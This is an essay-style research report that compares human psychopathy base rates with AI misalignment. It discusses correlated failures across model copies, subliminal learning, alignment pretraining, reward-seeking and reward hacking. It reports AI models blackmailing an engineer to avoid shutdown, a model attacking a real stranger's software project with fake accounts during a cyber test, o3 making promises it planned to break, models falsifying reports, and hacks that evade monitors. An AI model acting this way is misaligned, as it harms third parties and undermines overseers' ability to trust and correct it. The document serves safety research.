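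Suppose a given mind has a 1.2% chance of being psychopathic. Among 1,000 people who vary independently, we expect about 12 psychopaths, and the actual number will usually be between 5 and 19. The other 988 or so can warn each other, refuse to deal with them or lock them up. Now suppose a company trains one model with a 1.2% chance of turning out psychopathic, and runs 1,000 copies of it. The expected number of psychopathic copies is again 12, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000 because the copies are all the same model.

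| | Average number affected | Chance that none are | Chance that all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent people | 12 | about 6 in a million | practically zero |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 12 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

In general, if *n* minds each have a probability *p* of being affected and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number affected is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

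The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 3.4 for independent people (*ρ* = 0) and 109 for perfect copies (*ρ* = 1). A correlation of just 0.1 raises it from 3.4 to about 35. A government that knew only the average of 12 would therefore know very little about the danger.

Copying also has advantages. Testing one copy tests them all, and a developer who finds a fault can correct or withdraw every copy at once, which nobody can do with people. But the developer has to find the fault first, and that is harder if the model behaves badly only in certain situations.

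Owain Evans, whose team found that bad behaviour learned in narrow training can spread, described this problem to Qureshi. The team tried three remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, adding corrective training, and giving the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. Afterwards the models seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the setting where they had learned it.

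Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of conversations about the sea and never otherwise, and that one conversation in 200 is about the sea. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 1,000. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations that don't mention the sea will see no misbehaviour. The overall rate also depends on how the model is used, so it would rise if a ferry company started using it. Running more copies wouldn't protect the company, because every copy has the same weakness.

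Behaviour this rare can still do a lot of damage. Evans observed that a 1-in-1,000 chance of really misaligned behaviour would affect many people if a billion used a chatbot each month. If the chance applied once to each user, about a million people would be affected.

Copies also share milder faults. Evans's team asked Anthropic's Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Human advisers are biased too, but they work for different firms and their biases partly cancel out. A bias in a single model skews the advice to every customer in the same direction.

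### Traits that pass between models

Using models from several companies would help more if each model's chance of being psychopathic were independent of the others'. If so, and ten models each had a 1.2% chance, the chance that at least one was psychopathic would be 11%, but the chance that all ten were would be almost zero. The other nine could help contain a bad one, much as people do. But models from different companies learn from much the same human text, and many also learn from each other, so their chances may not be independent.

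Developers often train a cheaper "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", a process called distillation. Evans, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can transfer traits with no visible connection to the data. They taught a model to prefer owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and removed any numbers associated with owls. When they trained another model on the rest, it came to prefer owls too. Evans told Qureshi that the effect, which his team calls subliminal learning, was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model.

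A simplified calculation suggests why shared ancestry matters. Suppose the student still has the original weights, and the teacher's differ from them by a small change Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how sensitive the output is to each weight. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

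Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even strings of numbers, therefore pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, unless the teacher's change has no effect on that output at all. If the two models had started from different weights, a change that produced a love of owls in one might do nothing of the kind in the other. Real training takes many steps and is messier than this, but Evans says similar effects appear even in tiny neural networks.

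A lack of concern for people might spread from a teacher model to its student in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. If so, removing the teacher's obviously bad outputs would not be enough to protect the student. People do not pass on traits such as callousness through lists of numbers.

Subliminal learning is closer to heredity than anything in ordinary pretraining. It also means that ten models may not be independent cases. If all ten share a base model and a teacher, they may also share a fault, and the chance that all ten have it could be closer to 1.2% than to zero.

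### What a base rate for AI would require

The most direct way to find a base rate would be to train the same kind of model many times, with different starting weights and a different order of text each time, and then test every model in the same wide range of situations. The share of runs that produced a callous model would be a base rate for that method of training. Each model would count once, however many copies of it existed. Counting the bad replies from each model separately would show whether a few models were bad all the time or all of them were bad occasionally.

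To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the human figure of 1.2%, a developer would need 249 good runs in a row, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. If *n* runs all turn out well, the highest failure rate still plausible at that level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 14% after 20 runs.

Repeating only the post-training would take less compute, but every run would then start from the same pretrained model and share any fault in it. Using small models would take even less, but the results may not apply to large ones. Evans says that researchers don't understand well how the spread of bad behaviour changes with a model's size, only that it seems to occur in larger models too.

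The developer would also have to decide what counts as callous before looking at the results. Psychologists have to make the same decision for their questionnaires, and a developer would be tempted to choose a lenient cut-off. If the developer changed the rewards or the training text, the resulting systems would form a new reference class, and the old rate would be only a rough guide to theirs.

Models already on the market are poor evidence of how reliable training is. Companies presumably fix or discard their worst attempts before release, which would make training look more reliable than it is. Many released models are also related, so ten successful models trained from the same teacher model might provide little more evidence than one.

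## Whether learning moral concepts produces moral motives

Training the same kind of model many times would show how often it turns out callous, but not why. Part of the reason must be what the model learns from its training text. Human writing is full of promises, apologies and accusations, and a model can't predict it well without learning what people count as cruel, unfair or dishonest. Any current chatbot can explain why blackmail is wrong, but it is less clear that knowing this makes a system less likely to blackmail anyone.

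Philosophers disagree about whether people's moral judgements necessarily motivate them. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it. Externalists think the motive comes from something separate, such as concern for others, so a person could make the judgement and have no motive to act on it. Both sides often discuss psychopaths, who seem to know the rules and break them anyway.

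### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser state the externalist reading in the title of their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths Know Right From Wrong But Don't Care*. They gave psychopathic offenders moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, and found that the offenders judged them much as other people do. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a later study of psychopathic traits and moral decisions, cites their explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but have too little motivation to act on that knowledge.

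Other researchers have looked for this gap by asking participants both whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person for several and whether they would do it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that participants with strong psychopathic traits made different choices from other people but similar judgements. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a second study with the same pattern, as well as evidence that psychopathic people find moral conflicts less unpleasant.

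Dilemmas are an awkward measure of callousness, though. Someone who would sacrifice one stranger to save five may be cold, or may think that five deaths are worse than one, as many moral philosophers do. The results also conflict, with some studies finding that psychopathy makes no difference to people's answers and others finding that it makes them more willing to sacrifice the one.

A person may also be able to answer such questions without any feeling for the victim. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas allow this because they test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning about what words mean. The researchers instead asked members of the public about causing other people distress, and psychopathic traits did affect those answers.

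Another test is whether people distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. Most people say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would be wrong whatever the teacher said. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair found that a small group of psychopathic offenders didn't make this distinction, and he attributed the failure to a lack of empathy. But they had treated the conventional wrongs as moral ones, which a prisoner might also do to make a good impression.

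Eyal Aharoni and colleagues made that strategy useless by telling prisoners that exactly half of the acts on the list were moral wrongs. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse, but those who scored high on the emotional items of the PCL-R, such as lack of remorse, did worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers. *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical article, points out that the hint also made the task easier. It suggests that a clever person can sort the acts by working out how others use the word "moral", and needs their own moral sense only when this fails.

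Pretraining teaches a language model how other people use words, so correct answers to moral questions are even weaker evidence of good motives in a model than in a prisoner. An internalist might say that neither really judges anything to be wrong, and that both only report what other people call wrong. That would make internalism consistent with both cases, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the prisoner or the model will do.

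Researchers can partly separate what people find acceptable from what they think society accepts by asking about each separately. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers considered a set of dilemmas. The researchers asked some of them whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's understanding of social rules, the traits should be related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that people with these traits differ both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves. So "know right from wrong but don't care" is a little too simple even as a description of people, although few online workers are likely to be psychopaths in the clinical sense.

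### Empathy on request

Brain scans raise the possibility that some psychopaths can empathise but usually don't. Harma Meffert and colleagues showed people short films of a hand being hurt, and hurt the participants' own hands in a similar way. When participants simply watched, brain activity resembled the response to real pain less in the psychopathic group than in the comparison group. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, this difference disappeared when the researchers told the psychopathic participants to imagine what the person in the film was feeling. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* says only that the difference shrank.

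Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) came to the opposite conclusion in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. According to the subtitle, imagining another person in pain "does not evoke empathy" in psychopaths. They scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, while the men looked at pictures of bodily harm and imagined it happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined someone else, men with more of the manipulative and unfeeling traits had a weaker response in the amygdala and insula, two regions that usually respond to other people's pain.

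The two studies used different pictures and made different comparisons, so they don't settle whether instructions help. They also don't show what happens outside the scanner. A brain response to a film is limited evidence of concern for the person in it, and weaker evidence of willingness to give up money for their sake.

Aharoni's result fits Larsen's claim that the supposed deficits of psychopaths often fail to appear in experiments. Larsen takes this as a reason to drop the diagnosis. It is also a warning about AI, because if people who exploit others can pass tests of moral knowledge and empathy, passing such tests is a poor guide to conduct. But if Larsen is right, these people are not a special kind of mind that understands morality without caring about it. They would show only what was already known, that people with an ordinary understanding of morality sometimes treat others terribly.

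If Meffert's result holds up, part of what looks like indifference in psychopathic people could be a failure to think about the victim. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes research in which psychopathic participants responded to emotional information when they attended to it, but didn't seem to use it in later decisions.

### What models learn from text about AI

Researchers can control everything a language model reads, which they can't do with a child. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected material. They deliberately varied only the text about AI.

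One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with other web pages. This affected about 9% of the documents in the main stage of training. The other two models got the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs facing high-stakes choices consistently behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's. These documents were written as news stories, research papers or science fiction, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

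The researchers then gave each model, in the role of an AI assistant, 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown, would be useful for almost any goal. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the added documents described similar situations. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

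| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios with similar documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that answered at random would choose the bad one half the time. The model with added bad examples was close to that rate, so its choices don't show a preference for power. The bad examples also made no difference on the other scenarios. The good examples had a much clearer effect, cutting bad choices by 80% on the scenarios with similar documents and by 85% on those the documents didn't cover.

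All four models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing about loyalty, lies and broken promises. If learning these concepts were enough to make an assistant act on them, the unfiltered model should have done much better than chance. The scenarios weren't too hard for a model of its size, since the model trained on good examples was no bigger and chose well more than 90% of the time. The added documents may have taught that model to recognise the right answer as well as to prefer it. But most likely they connected moral concepts the model already had to a particular character, the AI assistant, as the persona account would predict.

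All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the advantage remained afterwards. When the models were given an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%.

Unexpectedly, the model with added bad examples behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that reading about bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. Something similar may explain why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, and a model that has never read about deception has not learned to reject it.

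The examples can come late. When the researchers added the good material only in the last 1% of pretraining, and used a tenth as much of it, the finished model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the material was included throughout. The good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The study trained only one model in each condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Its post-training left out the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that leading companies now use. Choosing between two written options shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may not match what the model itself would do over a long task with real tools. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley's team found with insecure code. So the documents gave the models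 a better starting point, but it did not withstand every kind of later training.

### Training that carried over and training that didn't

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a related problem in much larger models. In fictional scenarios, Claude and other companies' models sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tried to find the cause and fix the problem.

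In one example from the test, a model applies a moral concept but does not act on it. The model discovers that the man about to decommission it is having an affair. It writes that using this as leverage "could be considered blackmail", calls the matter a grey area and decides the stakes are high enough to go ahead.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether rewards in training had accidentally encouraged this misbehavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the test gave the model a task and tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. To test this, they changed the AI's name in one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under other names than as Claude,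 which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character.

Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI does the right thing helped surprisingly little. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
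| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with more discussion of values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting, because in that training the model never faces a dilemma itself or takes any action. Instead, it advises a person who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading supervision. Training on this advice worked as well on the tests as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and it worked better on a broader set of checks for bad behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal here too. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document explaining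 how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Training on text that resembled the test was less reliable. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations unlike its training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were only about difficult conversations, and a narrator described how the AI stayed calm or set boundaries. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded the model for being harmless, so it didn't test whether good conduct would survive rewards for completing a task by any means. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model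 from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating.

These results support a modest version of internalism for machines. Explaining why an act is wrong changed what the models did, even in a setting quite unlike the explanation. Bare examples of good behaviour changed it much less, perhaps because even a cautious schemer would refuse, while fewer kinds of character would write a page of thoughtful advice. On this reading, the moral concept had some influence on behaviour because training had made it part of the assistant's character, and knowing the concept was not enough by itself.

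Even then, the connection was incomplete, because the researchers got different answers when they asked a model what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Like the online workers, the model could describe a set of values more fully than it would claim them as its own. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model doesn't completely identify with the Claude character.

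Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of its models, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier work, which included several failures of this kind. But the earlier successes came from experiments on models that are now old, using a few tests the researchers knew well. In simulations in the summer of 2026, Anthropic still found serious misbehaviour when it looked for it in models from several companies.

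### An attack the model could recognise as harmful

Anthropic says it has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. That would include Claude Mythos 5, which took part in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt did no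 real-world harm.

In its reasoning, the model had described its target as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this excuse mattered. They replayed the incident offline and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue its task in one set of replays, and in another they stopped it and asked about the target.

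After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also sometimes attacked even though, when asked, they answered that the attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three of the models showed clear evidence of a gap. In a larger set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack 60% of the time, while the rates for seven other models ranged from 0 to 32%. All of these models can presumably explain why it is wrong to harm strangers, so differences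 in moral knowledge are unlikely to account for this range.

The effect of the explicit prohibition recalls the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. Information about the victim made no visible difference to whether Mythos 5 attacked, but a direct order stopped it most of the time. The model therefore acted somewhat as if the attack were like talking in class, something to avoid if an authority forbids it. The comparison isn't exact, because the model had also answered, when asked, that the attack was against the rules of the exercise. A blunt instruction may also have been harder to overlook than facts scattered through a long set of notes.

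### Not caring or not applying what it knows

A model that knows an act is wrong and does it anyway is easily compared to Cima's psychopaths. But the model might also act this way because it fails to connect its knowledge with the task. A tired doctor might similarly prescribe a drug to which she knows the patient is allergic, even though she cares about the patient and would stop if reminded.

Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of lapse. Depending on the model, it had reasoned explicitly about harm in between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it went ahead with an attack. In many attacks, therefore, the model apparently never considered harm. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Kutasov's work fits this too. Adding tools to ordinary safety exercises made the model improve faster on the fictional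 dilemmas, even though it had no use for the tools. It is hard to see why that would help if the model lacked only concern for others.

Forgetfulness can't explain the rest, because Mythos 5 often considered whether its target was real and then found bad reasons to think it wasn't. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. The model also became more likely to call the target simulated as it got further into the task, without any new evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

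A psychopath with no concern for a victim would not need to tell himself that the victim didn't exist. The excuses might therefore mean that harm counted for something in the model's decisions, and that the wish to finish the task distorted its judgement of the facts. In some replays, a model dropped a plan to attack one target after thinking about harm, though it later attacked another. But excuses are common in human text, and a model may have learned to write them without their affecting its decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as two separate problems, which is consistent with both explanations.

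It is not even clear what the model believed. In four other incidents, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on LessWrong, objects to this defence because it isn't obvious what counts as a model's belief when its reasoning is biased towards a convenient answer. Similarly, a swindler who has half persuaded himself that his victims can afford the loss isn't simply lying or simply mistaken.

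A reminder given in the middle of the task would help tell these cases apart. Let *q* be the share of runs in which the model considers the harm, *c* the chance that it attacks when it has considered it, and *a* the chance that it attacks when it hasn't. Then

P(attack) = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qc*

Suppose a forgetful model considers the harm in 40% of runs. It attacks in 10% of those runs and in all of the others, so it attacks in 64% of runs overall. An uncaring model might also attack in 64% of runs, whether or not it has considered the harm. Nobody could tell the two models apart from their ordinary behaviour. But if the researchers made each model write down who would get hurt before it acted, *q*, the share of runs in which it considers the harm, would rise to 1. The forgetful model would then attack in only 10% of runs, while the uncaring model would still attack in 64%.

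The replays come close to this test, but Järviniemi and colleagues asked their question in one copy of the conversation and let the task continue in another, so the model couldn't see its answer when it acted. A full test would keep the answer in the conversation. It would also include a second group of runs with an equally long but irrelevant question, because any interruption might change what a model does. If the model wrote that a real person would suffer and still attacked as often as before, forgetfulness would no longer be a plausible explanation.

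A model that made excuses would be harder to classify, since it could answer the question by denying that anyone was at risk. To test such a denial, researchers could keep the evidence about the victim the same but offer an equally good way to finish the task without an attack. If the model then described the victim as real, its earlier denial had depended on its motive for attacking. Researchers could also make the harmless method gradually slower and measure how much delay the model would accept to avoid hurting someone, since an uncaring model would accept none.

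Looking inside the model might give a more direct answer, for instance by showing whether it represents the target as a real person while writing that the target is fake. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so tests that rely on reading that reasoning may become less useful.

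Any of these tests could fail if the model realises that it is being tested. A question about who might get hurt strongly hints at the desired answer, and a model that wanted only to pass would give that answer. In the 100 invented scenarios, the newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Psychologists have the same trouble with prisoners who want parole, which is one reason a PCL-R rater reads the case files as well as interviewing the person. The closest equivalent for a model is a record of what it did in ordinary use, when it had no reason to think anyone was checking.

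## What training, testing and the market select for in AI systems

Nobody is sure why callous people are rare, but one likely reason is that for most of human history they had to go on living among the people they had cheated. AI systems don't face that pressure, and automated scoring, developers' tests and customers' choices determine which of their behaviours persist. This selection may favour very different motives from the ones natural selection gave people.

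### What kept human ancestors in line

The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, describes cutthroat competition as the normal result of natural selection, but he grants that altruism can evolve through kin selection and reciprocal altruism. Kin selection works because relatives share genes. A gene for helping a relative can spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the help costs the helper in surviving children, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the help has to be worth more than twice what it costs.

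Two copies of a language model have identical weights, so one could say that their relatedness, *r*, is 1. But helping another copy doesn't normally lead to more copies, because the company decides how many to run. That would change if developers scored copies as a team, but the copies might then become loyal to other AIs, which doesn't benefit people.

Reciprocal altruism depends on meeting the same partner again. Suppose that cheating brings a single gain *g* and ends a partnership worth *v* at each future meeting. If the chance of another meeting is always *w*, the expected number of future meetings is *w*/(1 − *w*), and honesty pays when

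*vw*/(1 − *w*) > *g*

If cheating once gains as much as five honest meetings, honesty is the better strategy only when *w*, the chance that the two will meet again, is above 83%. Villagers who dealt with each other for decades would easily have met that condition. A chatbot may talk to someone once and keep no memory of it. Its maker wants the customer to come back and so has a reason to train it to be honest, but the chatbot itself may not have that reason.

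| Pressure | Human ancestors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Kin | Helping relatives spread shared genes | Helping other copies rarely produces more copies |
| Reputation | Gossip followed a person for life | A bad name attaches to the product, and changes the weights only if the developer retrains it |
| Punishment by peers | Victims and neighbours could shun, injure or kill a cheat | Other AIs seldom punish, but developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model |
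| Repeated dealings | Often decades with the same few people | Often a single conversation, sometimes with stored notes |
| Death | Ended any chance of more children, and people evolved to fear it | Developers retire models, which have no evolved fear of it |

The biggest difference is in punishment. Prison may deter a psychopath from stealing, but it doesn't directly weaken whatever in his brain made him steal. Reinforcement learning does something like that to a model, thousands of times over. No human community has had such power over its members. However, it only works on behaviour that the scorer detects and marks down.

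### Learning to please the grader

A coding agent can earn the same reward whether it wants to write good software or only to get a high score. The online essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that how common each motive becomes depends on how well it does in training and how likely the model was to have it at the start. The essay compares this to Bayesian updating, with the starting probability as the prior.

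A model is reward-seeking if it tries to work out what its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward, and then does that. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, this looks the same as sincerely trying to do the job. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

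The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used an AI to write thousands of false documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were trivial, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. If *R* is how often the model uses single quotation marks, the measure is

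gap = *R*(grader wants single, leadership double) − *R*(grader wants double, leadership single)

A positive gap means the model agrees with its grader. The researchers compared the gaps on a log-odds scale, which accounts for styles that a model already uses almost always or almost never.

The conflict was necessary because models draw conclusions from what they learn. In an earlier attempt, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its style no matter which party that was. When it learned that EU law required a certain style, it reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law.

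To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way before this training.

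They then tested four snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The balance between users, leadership and EU law hardly changed, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and patchy on the other two.

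The last experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
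| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise rose about 2-fold in the early snapshot and about 68-fold in the late one when the model believed that the grader wanted the task finished. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, concluded that the grader would probably fail an honest answer, and made the promise while planning to break it. The pattern was the same in a second task, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports for a regulator.

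When the late snapshot of o3 thought that the grader valued honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time, less often than the early snapshot. This suggests that training didn't simply make o3 less honest, which should have made the late snapshot break its promise more often than the early one in both conditions. Without any false documents, though, the late snapshot broke the promise nearly as often as in the 87% condition.

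The released o3 had other training as well and may behave differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Perhaps it had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, but we can't tell which from one failed replication on a different model. The result is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

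### Why variety might make it worse

More varied training may discourage tricks that fool only one grader, but it may also encourage AI systems to seek reward in general, because pleasing the grader is useful in every task that has one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, including seeking reward.

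An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that training lasts 1,000 rounds and that each rewarded use makes a strategy 1% more common relative to the alternatives. A model starts with a separate trick for each kind of task, each 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and all the strategies work equally well. If there is only one kind of task, its trick and reward-seeking grow at the same rate, so the trick stays 10,000 times as common. If there are ten kinds, each trick is rewarded in only 100 rounds while reward-seeking is rewarded in all 1,000, so each trick ends up just 1.3 times as common as reward-seeking. With twenty kinds, reward-seeking ends up more common than any single trick.

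*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion with its own toy model. Reward-seeking could start out extremely improbable and still win if the training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Sincerely trying to do what people want is also a general strategy, and it would benefit from variety just as much. If human text makes this motive much more common than reward-seeking at the start, it could stay more common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's traits before reinforcement learning affect which traits the training amplifies. In 1,000 attempts, a motive behind 2% of a model's attempts will have about 20 chances to earn reward, while a motive behind one in a million will probably have none.

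The sincere motive becomes less common relative to reward-seeking when the grader makes mistakes, because only the reward-seeker exploits them. Suppose the sincere motive starts 1,000 times as common, and the grader rewards something the developers wouldn't want in 1% of tasks. With the same 1% growth per reward, reward-seeking would take about 69,000 rounds to catch up. If the grader is wrong in 10% of tasks, it would take about 7,000. In this example, better graders delay the point at which reward-seeking overtakes the sincere motive, but they don't prevent it unless they are perfect or developers stop training first.

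Researchers also worry about schemers, models that behave well in training only to protect some long-term goal of their own. Schemers are closer to the popular picture of a psychopath than reward-seekers, which need not be patient manipulators. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer has to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its plan. In training it always does, so the checking never changes the model's behaviour and might disappear, leaving a model that just pursues whatever gets it selected.

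### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking is getting a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. Højmark and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained to cheat sided with the grader more than the original models did, although reward hacking can also be a narrow habit without any general tendency to side with graders. When the models chose between two ways of writing a list in code, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

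Højmark and colleagues write that models which learn to cheat in training also behave worse in very different situations, citing a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as part of the evidence. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. This spread from cheating to other misconduct resembles the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code.

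One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model may still learn the shortcut, but taking it no longer breaks the developers' rules. Betley's control experiment with the security course used the same idea. According to Højmark and colleagues, the method can still leave a model with bad habits.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that punishing cheating, the obvious alternative, can backfire, because the hacks a monitor fails to detect still earn reward. By the end of training, the monitor may miss most of the hacking. Natural selection has the same effect when predators eat the visible insects and leave the camouflaged ones.

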